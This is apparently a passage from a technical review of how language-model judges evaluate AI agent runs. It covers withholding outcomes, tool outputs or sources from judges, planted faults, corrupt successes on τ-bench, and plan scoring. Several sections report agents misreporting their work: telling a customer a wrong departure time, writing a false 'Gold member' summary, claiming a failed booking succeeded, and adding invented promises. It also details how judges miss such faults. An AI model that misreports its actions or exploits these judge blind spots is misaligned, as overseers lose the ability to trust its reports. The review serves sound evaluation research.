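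| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | no | yes | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | only at full price | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | no | no | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | yes | no | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | – | 33% | 0% |

Overall, the reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs and the step-checking judge 86%.

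### Why recall misleads

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. The reply-only judge's recall is between 34% and 76% on the first four faults, although it can't see any of them. These faults don't change the reply, so the judge receives the same text for the faulty run and its fault-free original. It gave both the same verdict in all 151 pairs, which means it flagged a faulty run only when it also flagged the original.

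How often the judge flagged clean runs depended on the type of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 clean runs that involved an expired return window, a non-refundable item or the wrong customer. The program can plant an unauthorized refund only in cases with a restocking fee, which is why recall for that fault looks so high.

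Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with its own original:

Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the original flagged) / all pairs

In the main test, the judges had scored the originals of 251 of the 300 faulty runs, giving 251 pairs. The reply-only judge flagged only the faulty run in 43 pairs and only the original in two, so its Δ is 41/251, or +0.163. The step-checking judge's Δ is +0.829. The reply-only judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, but subtracting these rates gives 0.28, which is too high because the faults fall disproportionately in cases where this judge flags clean replies.

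Sorting the faults by whether they spoiled the result doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, but this doesn't show that it is good at detecting bad outcomes, because 55 of those 105 flags were for runs whose reply had not changed. After pairing, the figure is +0.39.

Recall can also change when a judge's ability to detect faults doesn't. In October 2026, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that runs the model, with the same weights and prompt. Its recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and it flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33. Its Δ on those faults was zero both times, meaning it couldn't detect them in either test. A developer who tracked only recall would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting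 them.

A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest recall, at 99%. Given the step-checking prompt, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, for a Δ of −0.012. It named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could often locate a fault, but its verdict didn't depend on whether there was one. Mohammadi tested only one prompt, so a different one might have helped.

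### When faults are rare

Three-quarters of the test runs are faulty, so even a poor judge's flags are usually right. The reply-only judge flagged 217 runs, of which 184 (85%) were faulty. In a real service, faults should be much less common. If 5% of runs are faulty, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

(0.05 × 0.613) / (0.05 × 0.613 + 0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 0.09

In 10,000 runs, the judge would flag about 307 of the 500 faulty runs and 3,135 of the 9,500 clean ones. A person checking the flagged runs would read about 11 for each fault found, compared with 20 if they picked runs at random. Part of this advantage is an artifact of where Mohammadi's program could plant faults.

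The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, which implies a precision of 1.00. But 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, which would lower its precision to 0.55.

### Seeing the steps and being told to check them

The two 14B judges differ in both their instructions and what they read. To separate the effects of these differences, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of instructions and input. The judges also scored the missing originals, so every faulty run is paired with its original.

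| Judge reads | Judge's task | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Assess the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

A judge needs to see the steps to catch faults that leave the reply unchanged. A judge that saw them but was asked only about the reply still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and six of the 50 redundant lookups, so the instruction to check each step mattered for those two faults. Adding the steps made no measurable difference for faults that change the reply.

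The step-checking judge was particularly bad at noticing invented promises. One faulty reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and approved the run with 92% confidence, even though its instructions required the reply to assert only what the tools support. Mohammadi's program used four invented sentences. The judge flagged one of them, the offer of a €10 voucher, in eight of eight runs, and the other three in one of 42.

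The judge missed the promise in 41 runs, and in 39 of them its written reasoning mentioned the reply. It apparently read the reply without comparing it with the evidence. Taking a majority vote of three readings tripled the cost and didn't help, because the judge mostly missed the same promises each time. A separate check of the reply might work better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

This experiment measures how much worse judges do when they can't see the process. It doesn't test outcome masking, because the step-checking judge sees the reply and every tool output, including the result of the refund, and neither judge sees the checker's verdict.

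The planted faults may also exaggerate how much hiding the steps hurts a judge. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 cases, and the rule checker found a fault in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of them and the step-checking judge six. Of the 47 cases that the checker passed, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge four. The reply-only judge's flag rate was therefore 46 percentage points higher on faulty cases than on passed ones, compared with 38 points for the step-checking judge, whose large advantage disappears here. Thirteen faulty cases are too few to rank the judges, and the checker can't detect invented promises or redundant lookups. But none of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's, and whenever the agent reported a refund, it gave the amount it had actually paid. Faults that leave no trace in the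 reply may therefore be less common in real runs than in the test set.

### Successes that broke the rules

Cao and colleagues audited runs by three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service that decides success mainly from the final state of a database. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but violates at least one of six requirements. The agent must follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claims to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. A GPT-5 judge checked each requirement. The table shows the success rates before and after the researchers removed the corrupt successes.

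| Agent | Retail | Retail, procedure counted | Airline | Airline, procedure counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Counting procedural violations as failures reverses the order of Mistral and Kimi in retail. It also makes the agents look much less consistent. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

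Many of these violations are false statements rather than skipped steps. In one airline run, Kimi told a customer that a flight would leave at 5 p.m., when the tool output listed its departure as 23:00. It then booked the correct flight, so the run passed. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but wrote "Gold member" in its summary for the human agent who would take over. The database was unchanged, as the benchmark required. A judge that reads only the agent's messages would see both false statements but couldn't check them without the tool outputs.

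The audit depends on the GPT-5 judge, so Cao and colleagues checked its work. They read all 131 airline runs it had classed as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen errors of various types. For harmful or unnecessary actions, they compared the judge's reports with the lists of actions the tasks required, and the lists supported about 90% of the reports. If a tenth of the retail flags were wrong, GPT-5's corrected success rate would rise only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

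These checks cover only the violations that the judge reported, not those it missed, so the true rate of corrupt success could be higher. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the agents, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether this made it more lenient toward its own runs.

They also found a flaw in the benchmark while reading. An agent correctly refused to cancel a customer's ticket and offered a new booking. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have failed the run for changing the database.

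### Subtler faults in longer runs

The support-desk runs have only six steps, and most of the planted faults break an explicit rule. Wang, He and colleagues (*Time to REFLECT*, 2026) tested judges on research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report. They used a language model to plant one fault in a step or a passage of the report, and two people confirmed that the edited version had the fault and the original did not. Of the 472 resulting pairs, 140 have a reasoning fault, such as repeating a search that has already failed; 132 have a tool-use fault, such as dropping one of the user's conditions from a query; and 200 have a fault in the report.

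Each judge scored the two versions separately. A detection counted only if the judge scored the original higher, and ties counted as misses. The table shows detection rates for six of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
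| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest detection rates were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in reports, so a judge that can see the steps may still miss a fault in them. Reading the report is not a reliable substitute. Qwen3 32B, which Yan and colleagues used as their main masked judge of coding runs, detected none of the reasoning faults. It almost certainly gave the original and the faulty version the same score each time, since even random differences would sometimes have favored the original.

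Wang and colleagues count only the cases where a judge prefers the sound version, so their rates are not comparable with paired discrimination, which subtracts the cases where the judge prefers the faulty one. A judge that assigned random scores on a fine scale would rarely produce a tie, so it would count as right almost half the time. On the other hand, some planted faults are tiny. In one report, the only change was from "admits" to "admit", and a reasonable judge might give both versions the same score out of five.

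Judges did better when they scored one step at a time. GPT-5.4's detection rate for reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. The main cause was probably that the judge was scoring the edited step, so it didn't have to find the fault in a long run. Hiding the outcome may also have helped, since the judge did not see later steps, as in *Counsel*. Faults that need wider context, such as shallow reflection on earlier results, were easier to detect from the whole run.

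Judges did even worse when Wang and colleagues asked them to pick the original run from a group that also contained four to seven faulty versions, especially when the faults were in the process. Developers set a similar task when they use a judge to select the best of several attempts.

### Rubrics learned from outcomes

A judge with access to the whole run can still accept a failed one because the agent describes it as a success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, call this over-crediting. They tried to reduce it by using true outcomes to write the judge's rubric (its scoring instructions) and then hiding the outcomes of the runs it scores. Their method works as follows:

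1. The judge applies a generic rubric to runs whose outcomes are known.
2. A program collects the runs that the judge got wrong.
3. A language model reads these runs with their true outcomes and revises the rubric. It has to describe evidence that is visible in a run, without mentioning the benchmark's reward.
4. The program keeps the new rubric if it agrees with the outcomes of a separate set of runs at least as well as the best one so far.

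After many rounds, the best rubric is fixed, and the judge applies it to new tasks without seeing their outcomes. The rounds change only the judge's instructions, not the model's weights. The final rubric for τ-bench has five criteria, including that the agent must complete the customer's request with explicit confirmation and make no tool errors.

Quinn and colleagues tested the learned rubric on 62 new τ-bench runs, 52 of which had failed. The judge passed nine of the failed runs with the generic rubric and six with the learned one. In one of the three it newly caught, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Adding four labeled runs to the generic prompt instead raised the number of false passes to 17.

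The drop from nine over-credited runs to six is only a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as over-crediting "about half as often". The judge's verdicts differed between the two rubrics only on the three runs that account for this drop, and three differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the learned rubric reduced false passes from 23 to 22 of 47. It also ranked purchases slightly better by how well they matched the request, but its scores were further from the true ones on average.

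The judge was weak with either rubric. It recognized only two of the 10 successful τ-bench runs. Its verdicts matched the outcome 77% of the time with the learned rubric, but marking every run as a failure would have matched 84% of the time. Quinn and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might benefit more from the learned rubric or might not need it.

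A learned rubric also depends on the benchmark's definition of success. τ-bench gives full credit to runs like the one with the wrong departure time. If the judge fails such a run during training, the method counts the verdict as an error and revises the rubric to accept similar runs. The rubric may then become better at predicting success and worse at recognizing sound work. A developer could avoid this by removing corrupt successes from the training data, but someone would first have to audit the runs.

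## Withholding the correct answer and the supporting evidence

A judge can check an agent's work without knowing how the run ended, but it needs the material the agent worked from. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only the reply missed the error in all three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge had no information about the outcome in either condition.

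### A stronger judge or better evidence

Kumar and colleagues tested judges with and without this kind of source material on summaries, translations, answers and other short texts, but not on agent runs. In one experiment, three judges looked for errors in 300 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had already marked the faulty passages. The score, F1, combines precision and recall, measured here by the amount of text flagged:

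F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus without the source scored well below Flash with the source, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much. Replacing Flash with Opus, the stronger model, helped mainly when the judge had the source to check the answer against, raising F1 by 0.140, compared with 0.024 without the source.

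The stronger model's advantage did not carry over to a second test, in which the judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones, so guessing scores 0.5. All three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

Judges without the source often flagged correct text as wrong. On RAGTruth, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source. On news summaries, Flash flagged 80% of correct sentences without the original article and 31% with it, but having the article also reduced the share of faulty sentences it caught from 93% to 84%. A developer who hides the source therefore risks penalizing agents for accurate statements.

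The judge may need only a small part of the source. When it received the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its recall and raised slightly more false alarms. But these recall figures depend on a language model that decides whether a judge's complaint matches a marked error. In another comparison, giving the judge the source raised recall from 65% to 91% under that matching method but made no clear difference under a stricter one. The F1 scores and the results for the 1,100 claims don't depend on this matching.

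### When a system acts on the judge's reports

When a judge wrongly reports errors, it does more damage if a system then tries to fix them. Kumar and colleagues gave models instructions whose requirements, such as length and format, could be checked by a program. The models' first responses met 84% of the requirements. This fell to 70% after the models revised their responses using reports from a judge that had seen only the response. It rose to 87% when the models were simply told to revise, 88% when they used reports from a judge that had read the instructions, and 90% when they used the program's own list of failures.

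Reports from the judge that wasn't given the instructions led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, so Kumar and colleagues also tried showing it the user's request without the detailed requirements. Acting on its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by eight percentage points. The evidence from other tasks is weaker, because telling the model to revise without giving it a report also lowered accuracy. On factual questions, that instruction lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 3.7 for reports from a judge without the source. On arithmetic problems, it reduced accuracy from 88% to 69%, a lower result than with any judge's reports.

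Kumar and colleagues drew most of their predictions from cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves. They wrote down 83 testable claims and ran experiments for 81. Only 32 met the thresholds set in advance. The results went in the predicted direction for 50 claims, went in the opposite direction for 18, and showed no effect for 13. Broad predictions, such as that judges would do better with the source, mostly held, but more specific ones often failed. For example, they expected balanced accuracy to rise by at least 0.05 when a judge restated a long document before assessing a summary, but it fell from 0.700 to 0.665.

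They recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they made them. Still, they report many failures, which is some reason to believe they didn't choose their predictions to fit the results. They also acknowledge that the theory deserves little credit for the findings.

### A correct answer in place of the source

Developers often have a known correct answer and might give the judge that answer instead of the source. Whether this works depends on how many correct answers a question or task has. The table shows Flash's balanced accuracy on news summaries and on factual questions with one right answer.

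| Evidence given to the judge | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Correct answer or summary only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

An accurate summary can include facts that the reference summary leaves out. Judges seem to treat these facts as errors, even when the article supports them. Giving the judge the reference along with the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Factual questions avoid this problem because a right answer has to agree with the reference, so the judge can easily recognize it.

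Most agent tasks are probably more like summaries, because there are usually several sound ways to fix a bug or research a report. This may be one reason Yan and colleagues' judge gained little from seeing the reference fix.

A judge that isn't given the correct answer may supply its own and grade against it, even when it is wrong. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question from the prompt of a judge without the source, balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, although they had predicted that this would make answers harder to assess. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to settle on its own answer and mark down anything that disagreed. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain, but it describes a plausible risk for judges that aren't shown the outcome.

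### Finding the step that caused a failure

The correct answer might help a judge work out where a failed run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using failed runs by teams of agents that answer research questions together. Because every run had failed, the comparison isolates the effect of the correct answer from that of the outcome.

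The judge had to find the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define using

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise 0

Here Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run, and τ′ is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours studying the logs to identify these errors.

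Because this definition depends on the outcome, an agent that skips an eligibility check but refunds the right amount has made no decisive error. The test therefore measures how well a judge can explain failures, not how well it recognizes sound work.

The judge, GPT-4o, read each log all at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. The table shows how often it named the correct step.

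| Method | Generated teams, no answer | Generated teams, with answer | Hand-built team, no answer | Hand-built team, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 13.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 25.5% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 24.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, giving the judge the correct answer helped it identify the responsible agent in all six comparisons, by 2 to 16 percentage points. For identifying the faulty step, the answer helped in three comparisons, hurt in two and made no difference in one, which contradicts their statement that it improved every measure. The losses are small, and for the hand-built team a difference of 1.8 points apparently represents a single run.

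The gains of 7 to 10 points for the generated teams are more convincing. Every method did worse there than choosing a step at random when the judge didn't have the answer, but two of the three beat random choice when it did. The answer may have helped most when the judge read part of a log, because the judge could use it to tell that the agents were heading in the wrong direction before reading their conclusion. For the hand-built team, whose logs ran to as many as 130 steps, the judge rarely found the right step with or without the answer. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results don't show how much a current judge would gain.

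### A list of evidence instead of an answer key

A developer can tell the judge what a sound run should establish without telling it the final answer. In *AgentVidBench*, the judge received three to seven milestones for each question about a video, each describing a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, such as finding the moment when a laptop's screen is visible. The judge also received the question, its 26 possible answers and the agent's trajectory, but not the correct option or the agent's choice as the grading program extracted it. It still scored correct runs much higher than incorrect ones.

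However, milestones can reveal the answer, just as the reference reasoning steps for image questions could. For example, if a question asks for the model code on a bezel, the milestone "Read the model code on the bezel as CF-19" contains the answer. The gap between the scores of correct and incorrect runs may therefore partly reflect information that the developers meant to withhold.

The judge was evidently responding to something besides the number of right answers. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered in a single pass without tools, they got 29% and 30% of questions right, but their average process scores were 0.55 and 0.44. The judge could have been responding to the quality of the reasoning or merely to how the models presented it.

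Milestones also leave agents more freedom than a worked solution does. Of the 100 explanations that people wrote for the questions, 85 contained exact times or other details of one route to the answer, but only one set of milestones did. An agent can find the same evidence in another way, and a judge that compares the agent's run with a worked solution may treat the difference as a fault.

### A file the agent never opened

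Some faults are visible only in the record of what the agent looked at. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, tested an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a simulated company. One question was whether an employee named Jamie had been involved in creating a page on the company's internal wiki on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and wrote that there was no such page. As evidence, it cited a meeting record and another employee's wiki page.

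Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, saw the question and the agent's written response, and scored the response 0.90 and 0.85 respectively. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking all wiki activity on that date, although it could not verify that the agent had done so.

Flynt scores such runs with a program that compares the agent's tool calls with a list of places it should have searched. For questions about whether something is missing, the formula is

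score = (0.3 × answer + 0.7 × search) × (1 − v)²

where v is the rate at which the agent broke access or time restrictions. The agent's answer scored 0 and its search 0.273. It broke no restrictions, so its overall score was 0.191.

Neither judge saw the tool calls, so the case Flynt presents as a failure of language-model judges shows the limits of judges that see only the agent's reply. A judge with the full trajectory could have seen that the agent had searched less widely than it claimed. To know that the agent had missed a relevant page, the judge would also have needed the list of places to search or the ability to search for itself.

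It is also a single case, and Flynt's broader results are a reason for caution about the scoring. On this type of question, the agent's answers scored 0.359 on average with access to the company's documents and 0.487 without any documents. Either the agent made poor use of what it found or the scoring penalized something other than wrong answers.

### A conversation cut off in the middle

Human raters can also miss a failure that isn't apparent in the conversation. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations without telling them the outcomes. Of the 40 conversations rated at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction, 57.5% had failed. The failure rate of the whole sample was almost the same, 57.3%, so the ratings contained practically no information about success.

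Bodhwani and colleagues also deliberately weakened some agents, for example by limiting the number of steps they could take. One conversation stopped in the middle of the task and earned no credit from the automatic checker, but its rating of 4.6 out of 7 was the highest among the degraded variants. The raters were assessing satisfaction, not the quality of the agent's process, and an unfinished conversation may have had less time to go wrong.

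A language-model judge that read the tool calls and the customer's goal predicted success with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for one that read only the conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional evidence, but the instructions differed too. The first judge assessed whether the agent followed policy and resolved the problem, while the second rated how the conversation felt. Mohammadi's experiment varied the instructions and the evidence separately, so it is a better test of the evidence's effect.

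A program can detect a run that stopped early by checking whether it ended normally. This check takes almost no compute, but it would have caught only 3.5% of the failures in Bodhwani and colleagues' main set of runs, because the rest ended normally. Developers who hide the outcome from the judge by removing signs of how a run stopped should still run this check separately.

### What to withhold

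The source material is usually the worst thing to hide, because it reveals little about how a run ended and contains much that a judge needs to assess the run. The verdict is the easiest thing for the judge to do without, since a developer can keep it and combine it with the judge's score later.

| Evidence | What withholding it protects against | What withholding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Very little, unless the source contains the answer | The judge misses contradictions and flags accurate statements as errors |
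| Tool outputs | The judge inferring the outcome from test results or error messages | The judge can't check the agent's claims or see whether it ignored a warning |
| Reference solution | The judge working out the outcome by comparison, or penalizing valid alternatives | Errors are harder to recognize when there is only one right answer |
| Terminal verdict | Outcome bias, and process scores that merely repeat the checker | The judge loses a clue to faults that it missed when reading the run |
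| Closing claim | False or overconfident reports of success | The judge can't assess whether the agent reported its work honestly or made false promises |

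## How reliably language models score plans before execution

A judge that scores a plan before the agent acts can't be swayed by the outcome, but it can still misjudge the plan. Because researchers need a standard other than the result to check its accuracy, they have used formal checkers, reference plans, lists of questions and human ratings. A judge can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another.

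### Three plans for three blocks

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) describes a problem in which block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put B on C. The hand can "pick up" a block only from the table, and it has to "unstack" a block that is on another block.

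| Plan | Actions | Valid? | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Pick up B, stack B on C | yes | yes |
| Wasteful | Unstack C from A, stack C on A, pick up B, stack B on C | yes | no |
| Impossible | Pick up C, stack C on A, pick up B, stack B on C | no | no |

Automatic planners produced the short and wasteful plans. The impossible plan is invented, but Google's Gemma 4 made the same mistake on this problem when it tried to pick up a block that wasn't on the table.

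A judge asked whether each plan is valid makes a false approval if it approves the impossible plan. If it rejects the wasteful plan because the first two actions cancel out, it makes a false rejection, since the plan still works. But rejecting the wasteful plan would be correct if the judge were asked whether the plan is efficient. A judge's error rate therefore means little until the developer has specified which question the judge must answer.

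Two other common questions are whether a plan is complete and whether it is safe. A plan whose only step is stacking B on C is incomplete because the hand isn't yet holding B. Blocksworld has no unsafe plans, but other tasks do. A plan for repairing the requests bug could be valid, complete and quick, and still begin by deleting the user's unsaved work.

Test-retest consistency is how often a judge gives the same answer when it reads the same plan again. A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it approves an impossible plan on every reading.

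### Checking validity with a program

If a task has exact rules, a program can settle whether a plan is valid. Armony and colleagues used one called VAL. It starts from the initial arrangement of the blocks, checks that the first action is possible, works out the new arrangement, and goes on to the next action. It stops at the first impossible action. If there is none, it checks whether the final arrangement meets the goal. Armony and colleagues measure how far a plan gets with

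LEA(π) = e / |π|

where |π| is the number of actions in the plan and e is the number that VAL can carry out before the first violation. The impossible plan scores 0/4, and the other two score 1.

Armony and colleagues tested how well language models write plans, not how well they judge them. On average, only 3.55 actions of a model's plan were executable, while the best possible plans averaged 9.47 actions. Their results also give a baseline for judges. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule by the first action, so a judge that checked only that action would catch all of those and never reject a valid plan. On plans like these, a judge that misses more than about 42% of the invalid ones does worse than this check.

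Older language models were unreliable at judging plans. In papers from 2023 and 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that models approved plans that a formal checker rejected as invalid. These results are a poor guide to current judges because the models predate today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A developer who has exact rules can run a formal checker and use the judge only for questions that a program can't answer.

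### Closeness to a reference plan

Most agent tasks have no exact rules. One alternative is to give the judge a good plan and have it measure how closely the agent's plan matches. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, did this for plans that answer business questions about customer calls. One question is how quality scores compare in unresolved calls where the customer's mood improved. The reference plan has six steps:

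1. Find the unresolved calls in a database.
2. Search their transcripts for a change of mood.
3. Extract the matching call numbers.
4. Fetch the scores for how well staff followed resolution procedures.
5. Fetch the scores for professionalism.
6. Compare the two sets of scores.

Nathan and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly criticize and edit each reference plan without running any tools, and human experts verified the final version. A program checked the agents' plans for circular dependencies, such as two steps that each wait for the other. Claude Sonnet 4 then matched the steps of each plan with those of the reference and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall. Plans with an F1 above 0.60 were graded "acceptable", those above 0.75 "good", and those above 0.95 received the highest of seven grades.

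The block puzzle shows how this can go wrong. If the wasteful plan is the reference, the short plan contains only two of its four steps, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The impossible plan shares three of the four steps and has an F1 of 0.75. Both would count as acceptable, but the impossible plan would score higher than the best one. If the short plan is the reference, it ranks above the impossible plan, but the impossible plan still has an F1 of 0.67 and counts as acceptable. Armony and colleagues reduce the first problem by generating up to five low-cost plans and comparing the model's plan with the most similar one. This is fairer to unusual valid plans, but it doesn't help to detect a plan that differs from a good one by a single step that makes it impossible.

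Nathan and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 score the plans on seven qualities, including the choice of tools, whether each step is a single executable operation, and whether the plan would fully answer the question. The weighted total is out of 100. When the planning models' prompts included examples of plans being revised, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total, 84.8, but only 30% of its plans earned one of the top two grades for closeness to the reference, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's. The same judge therefore ranked the planners differently depending on how it scored them. Nathan and colleagues report substantial agreement among their human annotators, but that alone doesn't show which ranking is better.

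### Yes-or-no questions about research plans

A reference plan can also be turned into a list of questions. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) sets the task of turning a short research idea into a full plan for a study. Its main test set contains 200 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. For each paper, OpenAI's o4-mini extracted the idea and the plan behind the published study, then wrote yes-or-no questions about what any sound plan for that idea should include. One paper examines whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, also make its answers less accurate. One question for that paper is whether the plan defines a measure of accuracy after a successful jailbreak.

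The judge reads a plan and answers every question. The plan's score is the share of "yes" answers in each of five sections, averaged over the sections. To test the judges, Huang and colleagues had two people independently answer the questions for 30 plans. The two agreed 88.4% of the time, and a third person settled the rest. Part of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

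κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of about 50%, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.884 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.77. The table compares five judges with the final human answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 25% | 9% |
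| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 28% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 7% | 4% |

A false approval here is a "yes" to a question that the humans answered "no", and a false rejection is the reverse. The false-approval rates are estimates based on the published accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that the humans answered "yes" to about 44% of the questions.

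As Huang and colleagues note, every judge was too lenient. At the error rates in the table, GPT-5-mini would give about 62% to a plan that deserved 50%, and GPT-5 would give it about 51%. If a developer only wants to rank plans, leniency would do little harm as long as it raised every score by the same amount. It would matter if some plans benefited more than others, for example because they mention everything vaguely.

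Huang and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge. Its accuracy was 89.6%, while the two human annotators averaged about 94%. The annotators agreed with each other only 88.4% of the time, but that understates their accuracy, because whenever they disagreed, one of them matched the final answer. The figures for GPT-5 also imply an accuracy of about 94%, so on this small sample the best judge was about as accurate as a person at deciding whether a plan contains a particular element.

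Answering the questions correctly is different from deciding whether the plan is good. Eight experts each rated the questions for one paper, and their average ratings for how well the questions covered the essentials were between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5. A sound plan could still fail some of the questions. For the jailbreak paper, GPT-5's plan lost credit for not citing work on a certain kind of attack and for not analyzing how the drop in accuracy varies with task difficulty, but a researcher could run a good study without either. Even if the judge answers every question correctly, the score partly measures how closely a plan resembles the published study.

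### Writing the answer key first

A plausible plan can influence the standard a judge uses to assess it. If a plan lists four places in the code to change, a judge may check that those four changes make sense and never look for a fifth. In *Harness Handbook*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having the judge write an answer key before it sees any plan.

The plans in their study are for changes to a harness, the software around a language model that builds its prompts and runs its tools. In one request, a user wants an agent to confirm three times in a row that it has finished, instead of twice, before its work is graded. The existing code records the first confirmation with a yes-or-no flag. Counting to three requires a number, so the programmer must change the line that creates the flag, the line that resets it for each run, and the main loop that uses it. A plan that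 changes only the main loop could look reasonable to a judge that reads the plan first, but a judge that has already listed the places to change can see that the plan omits two of them.

The judge works in two steps:

1. It reads the request and the unmodified code, then lists the places that a correct plan must identify and the ones that are easy to miss.
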